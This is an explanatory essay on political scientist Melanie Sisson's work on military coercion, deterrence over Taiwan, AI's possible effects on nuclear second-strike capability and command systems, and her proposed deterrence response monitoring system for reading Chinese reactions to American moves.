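# Melanie Sisson on military AI, deterrence and crisis stability

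## What does Sisson mean by deterrence, and what did she learn from studying force short of war?

Melanie W. Sisson is a political scientist and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. She studies how states use their armed forces to influence one another without going to war. Since 2020 she has also written about military uses of artificial intelligence, including whether AI that tracks forces, attacks computer networks, advises commanders or steers vehicles makes war between major powers more or less likely. Her answers start from a general account of deterrence and a statistical study of American military pressure after the Cold War. Neither involves AI, but her later arguments about it are hard to follow without them.

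Sisson's Brookings CV begins with two years at the FBI. From 2005 to 2014 she worked at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, and in 2013 she received a doctorate from the University of Colorado. After three years at a mental health centre in Denver, she returned to defence work in 2018 to run the defence strategy programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington institute. She then spent a year as vice president of analysis at Govini, a young company that makes AI software for national security, and joined Brookings in 2021.

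### Changing an adversary's mind

Sisson's broadest term is coercion. In *How the United States Can Use Force Short of War*, a 2020 Brookings webinar on her research, she defined it as the use of armed forces to shape another actor's behaviour. The coercer leaves the decision with the target but tries to change what the target expects to gain or lose. When the United States bombed Iraq for four days in 1998, it wanted Saddam Hussein to comply with United Nations resolutions on his weapons programmes, but he could still refuse.

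Coercion has two main forms. Deterring someone means persuading them not to act, as the United States tries to do when it threatens a damaging response to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Compelling someone means persuading them to start or stop doing something, as when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, pull out of Kosovo.

Force short of war is military activity that serves such ends. In Sisson's account, for example, the United States moved two aircraft carrier groups into the seas around Taiwan during a confrontation in 1999. For Sisson, force short of war can include violence as long as the target still has a choice. The Kosovo bombing therefore counts as coercion, but the 1991 Gulf War does not, because the American-led coalition meant to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait whatever Hussein decided.

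Many writers prefer the term "gray zone". Mitt Regan and Aurel Sari, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium* (2024), describe it as a wide, ambiguous area in which peace gradually blends into war. Sisson contributed a chapter to the book they edited, "Gray Zone Conflict and Military Affairs: Questioning the Premise". Her earlier work suggests why she would question the idea, though this connection is an inference. In *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, Sisson, Siebens and Blechman (2020) call the idea of competition "old hat" to historians and scholars, who have long assumed that states are always in contest for advantage. A test based on the target's choice also sets a sharp boundary, whereas the gray zone is a gradual transition.

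Crisis stability, a term from nuclear strategy, describes a crisis in which neither side feels pressed to strike first or to escalate. If two nuclear powers face each other over a blockade, and each is sure it could absorb an attack and still hit back, neither gains by firing early. Sisson (2021), in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence*, comes close to this idea when she describes an equilibrium without nuclear launches that holds even under the strain of an immediate conflict, as long as each side believes the other can retaliate (the capacity strategists call second strike).

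In the same paper, Sisson argues that every strategy of deterrence uses physical means to produce a psychological effect. In nuclear deterrence, the physical means are the weapons and their delivery systems. The psychological effect is the adversary's calculation that inaction is worth more than action, so the adversary does nothing.

Symbols make Sisson's logic easier to see, though she does not use them. Let G be what the adversary hopes to gain by acting, p its estimate of the chance of success, C the harm it expects to suffer, and S the value it places on leaving things as they are. Deterrence holds while S is greater than p × G − C. All four quantities are the adversary's estimates, so a new missile or a larger fleet affects deterrence only if it changes at least one of them. An adversary that misreads the larger fleet may change a different estimate from the one the deterring state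 meant to influence.

Deterrence therefore depends on perception. In the May 2024 Brookings explainer *What is deterrence, and what is its role in U.S. national defense?*, Sisson writes that it requires some knowledge of which costs and benefits the other side cares about, and the ability to communicate that its conduct will bring those costs or forfeit those benefits. Barry Blechman, her co-author, gave an example from the Balkans in the webinar. American aircraft first bombed air defence batteries and other military targets, and Milošević dismissed this as a sign that Washington was not serious. Blechman said he gave way only when the bombs began to hit things in Belgrade that he and his supporters valued.

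At that event, Sisson worried that the channels for such messages are poor. During the Cold War, a dense network of treaties, talks and exchanges connected Washington and Moscow. The two countries have since dismantled much of it, and the United States never had anything like it with China. She feared that a minor exchange could escalate far beyond what either side intended. That fear later led her to propose using machine learning to measure how adversaries react to American moves.

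### What the record of American coercion contains

Sisson's main evidence comes from the 2020 book she edited with James Siebens and Blechman. It follows a well-known earlier study, *Force without War* (Blechman and Kaplan, 1978), which examined 215 American shows of force since the Second World War. The 2020 book covers more than 100 incidents between January 1991 and June 2018, in which the United States made demands of 14 countries. American forces fired on a target in 21 of these incidents.

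The researchers included only incidents that involved a challenge to American interests, a decision to respond with the military, an identifiable target and a stated objective. They took the objective from the public statements of American leaders, at face value. They sorted the objectives into eight specific demands, such as leaving a border alone, not acquiring or moving certain conventional weapons, or no longer harming civilians. They counted a case as a success if the target complied, whether or not the policy achieved anything larger. American pressure on Haiti, for example, could count as a success without making Haiti a democracy.

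By that measure, American efforts failed about as often as they succeeded, at a time when no other state came near the United States in military power. Success rates varied widely by goal. Sisson (2022), in *Taiwan and the Dangerous Illogic of Deterrence by Denial*, counts 35 efforts to deter territorial aggression, and in 32 of them the target refrained. All three failures were NATO operations in the former Yugoslavia. Attempts to change a regime by limited force succeeded 17 percent of the time. If the overall count and the territorial count use the same unit, the United States succeeded in only about three in ten of the non-territorial cases.

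Paul Huth and a colleague at the University of Maryland ran the statistical analysis, which looked for the separate effect of each circumstance on the target's compliance. One of the most durable results was that sending forces into a region from outside raised the chance of success. The type of force hardly mattered, and an amphibious group did as well as an aircraft carrier. The size of the American force already stationed in the region made no difference. Specific demands also raised the chance of success. Vague public threats lowered it, as did sanctions, whether they were already in place or Washington added them after the military had begun to move. Neither high-level talks nor bombing had a measurable effect of its own.

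More surprisingly, coercion worked better when different parties held the White House and Congress, and worse in presidential election years. Sisson attributes the first result to resolve, because a foreign leader has reason to take a military move seriously when two quarrelling parties agree on it.

She concluded from this work that "military coercion is communication". A ship that sails in from another ocean sends a signal, while a force that has been in Germany or South Korea for decades draws little notice. This fits her theory that coercion depends on what the target notices and believes. But the theory is only one interpretation of the statistics. Washington chooses when to send forces, and it probably sends them more readily when it cares more. The target may then be responding only partly to the ships and partly to how much Washington cares, which it can judge in other ways. Sisson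 and Blechman describe the findings as causal, but with historical data that claim depends on the model having captured such hidden differences. Sisson herself raised this problem in the case of bombing, which tends to happen when both sides are already unwilling to back down.

The data have their own weaknesses. Blechman explained that military records had become more heavily classified and less systematic since the 1970s, so the team relied on news archives and other open sources. Most of the cases come from eight or ten countries. The researchers left out the War on Terror and did not study cyber operations, although Sisson saw no reason in principle why coercion could not work there. Deterrence successes are also easy to miscount, because a state that holds back may never have planned to act.

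The study also covers only what specialists call immediate deterrence, in which a challenge has already arisen and Washington responds. Sisson told the webinar that it does not cover general deterrence, the everyday work of preventing challenges from arising. Every incident in the data is therefore one that the forces already in the region had failed to prevent. The finding that the size of those forces made no difference applies only to these incidents, and it cannot show how many other challenges the same forces had prevented.

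### Denial or punishment over Taiwan

Sisson used the study in her 2022 paper on Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an invasion. Deterrence by denial tries to convince China that the attack would fail, which lowers p in the notation above. Deterrence by punishment raises C by trying to convince China that even a successful attack would do it too much harm. Punishment can include sanctions, export controls and diplomatic isolation, as well as arms for Taiwan, which would increase China's losses in taking and holding the island.

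Sisson's first objection to denial is that it promises to defeat an invasion, so if deterrence fails, the United States is committed to fighting a nuclear-armed state as soon as the invasion begins. Punishment lets the president decide what to do, including whether to go to war later. Sisson does not think American interests in Taiwan are vital enough to justify committing to war in advance. She finds little evidence that allies would lose faith in the United States if it did not fight for a partner with which it has no defence treaty, and she regards predictions that China would dominate Asia after conquering Taiwan as speculative.

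Denial also requires Beijing and Washington to read the military balance the same way. Drawing on decades of research into the causes of war, she argues that leaders are bad at this. They misjudge capabilities, hide their own, and sometimes choose to fight when defeat is nearly certain. The 32 successes in 35 cases suggest to her that a state can prevent territorial aggression without demonstrating that it would win.

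That last step is the weakest. Those 32 targets faced the United States at the height of its power, when American forces could generally deploy and operate as they wished, as her own book says in its opening. The targets may have held back because they expected to lose, which would be deterrence by denial. We cannot tell from the record which explanation is right. The record also concerns immediate deterrence, while the argument over Taiwan is largely about how to arm and position forces so that no crisis begins.

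Her findings on sanctions are also awkward for her, because punishing China would rely heavily on sanctions, and in the data sanctions were associated with less compliance. Blechman attributed this to targets often reading sanctions as a sign that Washington does not want to fight. Sisson has a partial reply, since the study did not examine sanctions in their own right, and threatening sanctions differs from imposing them. But the finding is still strong evidence for critics of punishment.

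Elbridge Colby, the strategist whom Sisson cites most often on the other side, wants China to believe that opposing forces would deny it "the ability to invade and hold Taiwan". David Ochmanek of RAND, whom she also quotes, reasons that the most credible way to deter an aggressor is to confront it with the prospect of failure. A defender of denial can strengthen this argument by pointing to how much Taiwan matters to Beijing. According to Brookings (2026), the Chinese Communist Party has always seen Taiwan chiefly as a question of sovereignty and the regime's legitimacy. Leaders who think their own rule is at stake may accept costs greater than any C that Washington can credibly threaten. Lowering p still works on them, because a prize they cannot win is worth nothing to them, however much they want it. Leaders may misjudge their chances in battle, but they can misjudge the cost of sanctions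 as well.

In practice few people choose only one. CSIS's *The Collapse of One China* urges Taipei and Washington to build forces that could deny or at least delay an invasion, and to make Xi Jinping expect worse consequences if he attempts one. Sisson herself has moved some way towards a mixture. In a September 2022 Brookings paper with Michael O'Hanlon and Caitlin Talmadge, she backed the Pentagon's "integrated deterrence", which combines military strength with allies and with economic and diplomatic tools. The three also wanted Washington to reaffirm its One-China policy, a step that works on S by giving Beijing a reason to find the present arrangement tolerable.

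By 2024 her case against denial depended more on whether the United States had the means for it. She conceded in Federal News Network's *Not-quite-accurate common assumption about military’s main purpose* that an American force that could crush any Chinese attempt would be a convincing deterrent, but she did not think the United States still had that option. She was also less worried than many of her colleagues, because trade through the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's semiconductor industry already make violence there very expensive.

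The best part of her 2022 argument, on crisis stability, survives these objections. Forces that must be able to defeat an invasion at any moment have to stand at high readiness, and Sisson warns that such forces are more likely to react under pressure than to respond with deliberation. That is a serious drawback between two nuclear powers that barely talk to each other, even if denial deters well outside a crisis. Punishment reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Her own version allows for limited military operations in Taiwan's defence and against Chinese interests elsewhere, and Beijing would have to judge how limited they were, quickly and with poor information.

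## Could AI undermine the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack?

Waiting for better information is much easier for a state that is sure of its second strike. In a 2021 paper on nuclear deterrence for the US Defense Department's Strategic Multilayer Assessment series, Sisson concludes that AI could weaken that confidence by helping a state find its rival's hidden weapons and by helping hackers break into the systems that carry the order to fire. But she doesn't think the logic of nuclear deterrence has changed, and she sees no alternative to mutual confidence in a second strike. According to her CV (Sisson 2025), she briefed US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, on emerging technologies and deterrence in February 2022.

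By Sisson's standard, a state has a second-strike capability if it can land even one nuclear weapon on the attacker's territory. An attacker therefore gains little unless it destroys its rival's whole arsenal or at least keeps any surviving weapons from being launched. Sisson still calls deterrence fragile in practice, because it relies wholly on a shared belief that retaliation is guaranteed. A state may fire early if it wrongly thinks its weapons are vulnerable, or attack if it wrongly thinks it can disarm its rival.

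### Finding hidden weapons

States have so far defended some of their missiles by putting them in hardened silos, keeping them ready for rapid launch and spreading them out. They have hidden others by moving them around on trucks and in submarines, and AI threatens this approach most directly.

Sisson's first route combines several technologies that companies are developing largely for civilian customers. Sensors and cameras record more of the world in finer detail. AI software sorts through the recordings, and other programs can direct a device to act on the results without waiting for a person. Compact, long-lasting energy sources keep uncrewed vehicles running under water, on the surface, in the air and in space. With these technologies, a state might spot a missile truck leaving its garrison, send a drone after it and keep updating its position for a strike. The state might acquire this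 ability by accident, because sensors it deploys for conventional war will also detect nuclear forces. Sisson expects hiding on land to become steadily harder, and the oceans eventually to become easier to search. She calls this a medium-term threat.

A simple calculation, which is not Sisson's, illustrates why countries with small arsenals have the most to fear. If an attack destroys each of n launchers independently with probability p, the chance that none survives is p^n, which is higher for smaller arsenals whenever p is between 0 and 1.

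| Launchers | Chance that none survives if p = 0.9 | Chance that none survives if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

A state with 20 launchers will probably keep at least one against the less capable attacker (p = 0.9), but will probably lose them all against the more capable one (p = 0.99). Its obvious response is to build more. To keep the chance of total loss below 1 percent, it needs 44 launchers against the less capable attacker and 459 against the more capable one.

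Sisson expects states with few nuclear weapons to respond by building more weapons in more locations and by putting more of them in submarines, and she saw China doing both. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, also warns that AI tracking could set off an arms race if states come to doubt that they could retaliate. China's arsenal has kept growing, and the Irregular Warfare Center, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, expects it to grow large enough to force Washington to plan for deterrence among three powers. This growth fits Sisson's prediction but doesn't show that AI sensing is the cause, because American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons also give Beijing reason to worry about a disarming strike.

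Missile defence also affects whether a country can retaliate, because missiles that survive a first strike still have to get through. In an interview with Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani count better defences as a separate way to undermine retaliation. Sisson assesses American defences only in a footnote, where she writes that the United States has never successfully deployed a strategic defence, though it has shown some ability to stop a small number of missiles under prescribed conditions. A country with a badly damaged arsenal could fire only a small number of missiles, so even a modest defence would matter more after an effective first strike.

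### Hypersonic missiles, silos and submarines

Hypersonic missiles worry Sisson much less. They fly lower than ballistic missiles and can manoeuvre at great speed. Americans who fear them think they could escape detection, defeat defences and shorten the warning of an attack. Sisson found no consensus from tests and technical analysis that they do any of this. Even if they do, she argues, the United States has distributed its warheads widely, and those warheads will outnumber rival hypersonic missiles for the foreseeable future. Missile silos are the easiest American targets, but strategists knew they were vulnerable decades before hypersonic missiles appeared.

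This reasoning works better for the United States than for a country that depends on missile trucks. A truck is safe if it can move after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives, and a faster missile leaves it less time to do so. Sisson acknowledges that technologies may erode second-strike capability in combination, but she doesn't examine the combination of sensors and faster missiles.

Sisson would spend money on submarines and aircraft rather than silos. She expects the ocean to remain hard to search for longer than anywhere else, and aircraft can move. Silos are fixed, so an attacker can find them without AI. A defender of silos could reply that better sensors cannot expose them because their locations are already known. Destroying hundreds of silos would also take a very large attack. Sisson accepts that silos may help deterrence in general, but she does not consider them a meaningful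 answer to the new technologies.

Submarines have a weakness too, because no navy has 100 that carry missiles. Each boat counts as a single launcher in the calculation above, even though it carries many missiles. If a rival did learn to track them, a fleet would be like the small arsenal in the table.

### Attacking the order to fire

The second way AI could undermine retaliation is by helping an adversary attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which detect an attack, process and display the warning, and carry orders to the forces. These systems depend on digital equipment, and Sisson expects AI to make attacks on such equipment more sophisticated and effective. An intruder could disable the ability to launch or redirect missiles to other targets, and could also cause an accident or an unintended launch. Sisson writes that "nuclear deterrence would dissolve" if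 a state merely believed it had disabled its adversary's NC3.

Cyber weapons are cheap compared with missiles, which makes them attractive to weaker states such as North Korea and Iran, and non-state groups can use them too. Sisson considered this the more immediate of the two threats, but her evidence was indirect. She cited past Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hacking, and acknowledged that open sources did not show whether anyone had targeted an NC3 system.

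An attack of this kind breaks the assumption behind the table because it can stop many launchers at once. Let c be the chance that a cyber attack disables the whole force. The chance that no launcher can respond is then c + (1 − c) × p^n. With 100 launchers, p at 0.9 and c at 10 percent, the risk of total failure rises from 0.003 percent to about 10 percent. Building another 900 launchers would leave the risk at about 10 percent. Separate communication channels would help more. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of cutting each of three independent channels, it would have a 0.1 percent chance of cutting all three. But if all three ran the same faulty software, they could fail together. The risk of many parts failing at once is the strongest reason for Sisson's advice to make NC3 redundant and resilient.

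Cutting off a nuclear force's communications leaves its weapons intact. A submarine that misses an order on the first day may receive one on the second, so the attacker has to keep blocking its communications or sink it in the meantime. The defender can also arrange for retaliation without an order from its leaders. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes a Soviet example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). By most accounts, if the Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Such a system reduces the benefit of attacking the leadership but makes a false alarm more dangerous.

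AI also helps the defence. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University observes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that it can speed up the discovery and repair of weaknesses as well as their exploitation. According to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Pentagon is still making progress with some nuclear uses of AI, including NC3 cybersecurity, although such uses have had lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. Sisson's paper gives no way to tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

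### Does AI favour the hunter or the hunted?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes that AI will eliminate concealment. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that AI is better suited to deceiving an enemy than to seeing everything the enemy has. Herbert Lin of Stanford University explains the reasoning in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

Geist first argues that sensors can be faulty and enemies lie. An analyst needs some theory of which data to trust, and more data of the same doubtful quality won't provide that theory. In KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...* (2023), Geist told a radio interviewer that a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge.

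He also draws on computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. If 30 radar contacts may each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion combinations, and with 60 contacts, about a billion billion. Extra data can rule some of these out, but fitting the data together takes more computation. In the worst cases, the work grows faster than any plausible supply of computers, so the answer arrives too late for a strike.

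Finally, the state whose forces are being hunted will respond. It knows those forces better than the attacker does, so it can test decoys and other tricks in simulations before it needs them. Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, lists some of the tools Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", including faked radio signals, doctored images and objects built to fool image-recognition software. Geist thinks the techniques that might find a submarine are also the best ones for hiding it.

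Lin admires the book but qualifies its mathematics. Results about the worst case don't rule out success in ordinary cases, and an approximate answer can take far less computing than a perfect one. Also, no one has proved that fast methods for such problems cannot exist. But approximation is a poor basis for a disarming attack. Even in the table's most favourable case for an attacker facing 100 launchers, at least one launcher has a 63 percent chance of surviving. Deception can also save many launchers at once, because a trick that works against the tracking software in one place may work everywhere.

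Horowitz adds practical obstacles. To destroy a force of missile trucks, an attacker has to track them all at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. Underwater drones have to be quiet and long-lasting, but they are small, carry little power and struggle to communicate. Even monitoring the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a great many sensors, with better batteries and smaller electronics. Lin quotes an American air force chief who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface in the first quarter of the 21st century. That period has ended, and Horowitz still considers the task very hard, although he says the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

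Geist and Horowitz have the better case for now about what AI can actually do to hidden forces. But Sisson's argument depends partly on confidence, and governments can lose confidence in their own forces, or gain too much in their sensors, before the technology works. Horowitz expects the worst risks at that stage, when enthusiasm for a new system exceeds its performance. Deception doesn't fully solve the problem. A state has to keep its best tricks secret, so it can't use them to convince a rival that an attack would fail. And a rival whose sensors suddenly fail in a crisis may think that an attack has begun.

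Lonergan cites Geist as a more cautious voice but argues that AI has no uniform effect on deterrence, because it depends on the application and the strategic context. Better information can stabilize a relationship if it helps each side judge the other's intentions, which complicates Sisson's warning about sensors. A satellite image showing that a rival's launchers are still in their garrisons reassures the state that takes it. But continuous tracking of every launcher would frighten the rival, even if the same satellites did it.

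Sisson asks how AI affects confidence in a second strike, and Horowitz also considers how that confidence affects the use of AI. A state that trusts its deterrent has little reason to hand warning or launch decisions to unreliable software, but one that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first hour may accept the risk. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation relatively tempting, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles may come from a belief that its conventional forces are inferior. The low priority that Scharre and Depp report at the Pentagon is what he would predict for the United States, though he cautions that there is hardly any evidence yet.

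Together, the two arguments suggest a vicious circle, though neither author puts it this way. Better American sensors might make a weaker nuclear state doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might then automate part of its response, and Washington would have to worry about a mistaken launch.

### Agreements that are hard to verify

New submarines and better cyber defences would protect American forces but would not increase the other side's confidence in its own ability to retaliate, so Sisson also wants international agreements. One would limit how states use intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or how they target weapons. Another would prohibit physical and cyber attacks on NC3, including its satellites. She also proposes joint procedures for investigating and repairing damage by non-state hackers. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control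 of nuclear weapons does not cover any of these measures.

Sisson admits that arms control is difficult and relies mainly on the severity of the danger to persuade states to negotiate. Much of the difficulty is verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but verifying a limit on the use of sensors would mean checking what a state does with its data. Banning satellites would be self-defeating, because those that watch nuclear forces also watch conventional ones, and the United States uses satellites to check other arms agreements. Lonergan cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe showing that a technology's civilian uses, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy, affect whether arms control is feasible. Horowitz adds that a state may have to disclose what its systems can do, or even help make a rival's AI more reliable, to show that it is complying.

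A ban on attacking NC3 is clearer but no easier to verify, because an intrusion for spying can look like one for sabotage, and no government will open its nuclear networks to foreign inspectors. Some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so the ban would also protect targets that commanders want to hit in a conventional war. It would still be worth having without full verification, because every nuclear state has an interest in its rivals keeping control of their weapons, and a clear rule would give military planners a reason to leave NC3 off their target lists. The limits on surveillance are much less promising, because they would require states to give up information they also need for conventional defence.

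### When the war has already begun

Sisson returned to the danger of attacking nuclear systems in a later study that doesn't concern AI. For *Project Atom 2024*, Williams, Younis and colleagues (2024) asked her and several other specialists how the United States should respond if Russia and China both used nuclear weapons on the battlefield at nearly the same time.

Sisson's chapter warns against striking the enemy's nuclear infrastructure with conventional or cyber weapons, even to hit the unit that fired. A country may keep short-range nuclear weapons alongside the long-range ones it needs for a second strike. A limited reprisal could then look like the start of a disarming attack, and the enemy might respond with a massive attack. Ankit Panda, another contributor, urges similar caution about cyber operations against command systems or the sensors leaders use to follow events. An AI system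 that gave a commander a quick way into those networks would make this mistake easier.

In her chapter, Sisson goes further and advises against any American nuclear response, even to a nuclear attack on the United States. She reasons that any detonation has an unknown chance of leading to general nuclear war, which would be so destructive that even a small chance of it outweighs anything the United States could win. If the attack had already killed a quarter of the American population, she writes, a return salvo "destroys much but gains nothing".

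This is hard to reconcile with her 2021 paper, in which deterrence relies on the belief that retaliation is guaranteed. An enemy who expected a president to follow her later advice would have less to fear from American submarines, however well hidden they were. Sisson's partial answer, for a limited attack, is that the enemy still can't be certain the United States will hold back next time. That is a weaker basis for deterrence than a guarantee, but probably a more realistic one. It still requires weapons that survive and a working way to order their use, so the two threats she identified in 2021 remain just as serious.

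## Can advanced technology prevent a war that neither side wants?

Sisson doubts that better weapons will prevent war and has more faith in better measurement. In her September 2021 Brookings essay, *War is interested in you*, she criticised a growing belief in Washington that the best way to deter China and Russia is to build technologically superior conventional forces. The title comes from a warning by Richard Betts, who taught security policy at Columbia University when she was a student there. He told his audience that they might not be interested in war, but war was interested in them. Sisson takes him to mean, in part, that accidents and seemingly mundane decisions can start wars and spread them.

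Sisson accepts that armed forces will adopt machine learning, autonomy and hypersonic missiles, but she objects to assuming that these technologies will deter anyone. A rival may misread what a new system is for, especially when technology is changing so quickly that nobody can be sure how armies will use it. Better tools may also tempt American leaders to use force on problems that force can't solve, a mistake she thinks they made in Afghanistan. And a series of decisions that each look harmless can add up to serious mistrust. She therefore wants planners to look for ways their own strategies might cause a war, and to adopt new technologies selectively.

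The short essay gives no example of a rival misreading a particular AI system. Sisson's writing the following year on competition with China is more concrete, though its main example is trade policy.

### The race for military AI

*Succeeding in the AI Competition with China*, a policy brief by Sisson and four co-authors (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, September 2022), is mostly about education, technical standards, research funding and trade. Two of its recommendations bear on the risk of war: that Washington and its partners ensure AI-enabled weapons are properly tested, and that American experts meet their Chinese counterparts more often to discuss the safety of high-risk AI. The authors also considered export controls sensible if governments tailored them to advanced military technology.

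In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls on technology exports to China. The next month, Sisson argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Geopolitics, and the US-China Relationship* that such controls could not be narrowly military. Governments in earlier arms races knew which weapons they feared, but she wrote that nobody knows which applications of AI will prove useful in war, or when. The United States therefore has to hold back Chinese innovation in general to hold back China's military AI. She expected any slowdown to be temporary, because Chinese firms would invest in becoming independent of American suppliers. The damage to relations would last longer, since Beijing could now be certain that Washington wanted to constrain its development.

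Sisson also pointed out that, with the controls in place, the United States could no longer deter an attack on Taiwan by threatening to cut off China's access to the most advanced chips. In the notation introduced earlier, the controls reduced C, the harm China would expect from attacking, and probably lowered S, the value it places on leaving things as they are. Both changes weaken deterrence. The United States kept some leverage, because it could still threaten to tighten the controls or offer to lift them. A supporter of the controls could argue that slowing China's military development would lower p, its chance of success. Sisson doubted this would work, partly because no government controls where innovation happens.

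### Measuring how Beijing reads American signals

If the danger is misreading, a technology that reduces misreading should help. Sisson (2022) first made this case in *Avoiding traps and preventing war*, a speech she gave that December at an Air Force event commemorating Pearl Harbor. She urged her audience to "reduce the distance between the message sent and the message received". She repeated her worry that Washington and Beijing lack the familiarity that Washington and Moscow built during the Cold War, which she credited to surveillance, careful experiments and direct military exchanges. She proposed using sensors and statistics to test how China responds to American activity.

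Six months later she and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington research organisation, turned the idea into a design called deterrence response monitoring (DRM), which they described in Brookings' *A deterrence response monitoring capability for the US Department of Defense*. They reason that both governments want to avoid war because it would be so terrible, and that if it happens anyway, it will almost certainly result from miscommunication, misperception, miscalculation or accident.

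That conclusion is too strong. A government can want to avoid war and still prefer it to some other outcome, such as Taiwan's permanent independence. In her speech, Sisson herself cited Japan in 1941 as a state that knew it faced military disaster and attacked anyway. According to her 2022 paper on AI, one of the main purposes of Chinese military planning is to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan if the island declares independence. "Miscalculation" could be stretched to include a leader's mistaken belief that he will win such a war, but monitoring reactions to small American moves would do little to correct that belief. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington institute, puts more weight on leaders' choices. It argues that to avoid war, leaders must restrain themselves in a crisis without losing face, and communicate well enough for both sides to claim some success.

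But DRM could be worth having even if only a modest share of the risk comes from misreading, and Sisson and Patt rely on existing American forces to deter a large deliberate attack.

Their main example is China's maritime militia, a government-subsidised fleet of supposedly commercial boats that often harasses other countries' vessels. Monitoring it would take three steps.

The first is data acquisition. Nearly all large commercial ships must carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, and companies sell this data. A crew can switch the transponder off or falsify its signal, so DRM would add satellites that locate radio transmissions and cameras that show the type of ship. Radar satellites would cover nights and bad weather. Commercial satellites already return to the same spot within hours, and Sisson and Patt consider this often enough to follow ships moving at up to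 30 knots.

In the next step, data analysis, software joins the separate sightings into a track for each ship. Over time the tracks reveal a "pattern of life", meaning the usual routes and habits of individual ships and groups. In crowded waters it can be hard to tell which sightings belong to the same ship, and the number of possible combinations can grow very quickly. Geist raised a similar problem about hunting missile launchers. Sisson and Patt acknowledge the problem with ships in a footnote and suggest using several sensors, along with models of how ships move, to discard false combinations.

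The last step is anomaly detection. The software compares new tracks with the usual pattern and alerts an analyst when, for example, a boat leaves its normal route or two ships that rarely meet are side by side.

These steps alone would make a warning system, but DRM would also introduce deliberate tests. The US Coast Guard might hold a joint exercise with its Philippine counterpart, or a major news outlet might publish a report on illegal fishing in a particular area. Analysts would then check whether the militia's behaviour changed. The Pentagon would learn from many such tests which actions Beijing finds threatening and which it hardly notices. It could then avoid starting an unwanted crisis, or raise and lower pressure with more confidence that China would understand.

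Sisson and Patt compare this to advertising on Facebook. The company has to work out whether an advertisement caused a purchase or the customer would have bought the product anyway, so it runs repeated experiments and uses the results to improve its machine learning models' predictions. Apple's privacy rules later stopped it from measuring many responses directly, so it now estimates them statistically. The Pentagon would also have to infer effects it could not observe.

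They estimate that one experimental scenario would cost $50 million to $90 million a year. Data is the largest and least certain item, at $18 million to $58 million, followed by analytics at $15 million to $20 million. Computing would cost less than $10 million and staff no more than $3 million. The lowest figures for these items add up to less than $50 million, and the difference is unexplained. These figures also exclude the ships and exercises used in the tests. The programme would still be cheap by Pentagon standards. Project Maven, then the Pentagon's largest centralised data-analysis effort, cost about $250 million a year.

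### Has anyone built it?

There is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon has built DRM, but it has worked on similar ideas. The closest known system predates the proposal. Stone's *U.S. builds new software tool to predict actions* (2021), published by Reuters, reported that American commanders in the Pacific had developed software to predict when arms sales, naval transits or congressional visits to Taiwan might provoke an outsized Chinese reaction. The tool used data going back to early 2020 to calculate what officials called "strategic friction", and could assess plans up to four months ahead. The Next Web's *The US says it has a tool* (2021) criticized officials for giving few details of how it worked. From Stone's description, the tool learned from past events, whereas DRM would create new events to learn from.

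A more recent project sounds closer to DRM. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War (2026), listed "Project Grant" among seven priority AI projects. Its stated aim is to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That could describe a similar feedback loop, in which the United States acts, measures the response and adjusts. But this link is inferred from one sentence, and the official description doesn't mention Sisson or Patt. The department wanted a first demonstration of all seven projects within six months, but it has not made clear what Project Grant has produced.

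In the same memorandum, the department told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", almost the opposite of what Sisson recommended in her 2021 essay. A feedback loop can serve either approach, because the knowledge that helps a government avoid frightening a rival also helps it apply pressure more precisely.

### Too few tests and too many false alarms

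The objections that follow come from examining the design, not from a published critique, but the design also has an advantage. Sisson's historical study of force short of war could not fully separate the effect of the ships from that of American resolve, but an experiment can. If the Pentagon chose the dates of its exercises at random, any consistent difference in Chinese behaviour would probably come from the exercises. Sisson and Patt should have specified random timing, because without it, correlating American actions with Chinese reactions would repeat the weakness of the historical data.

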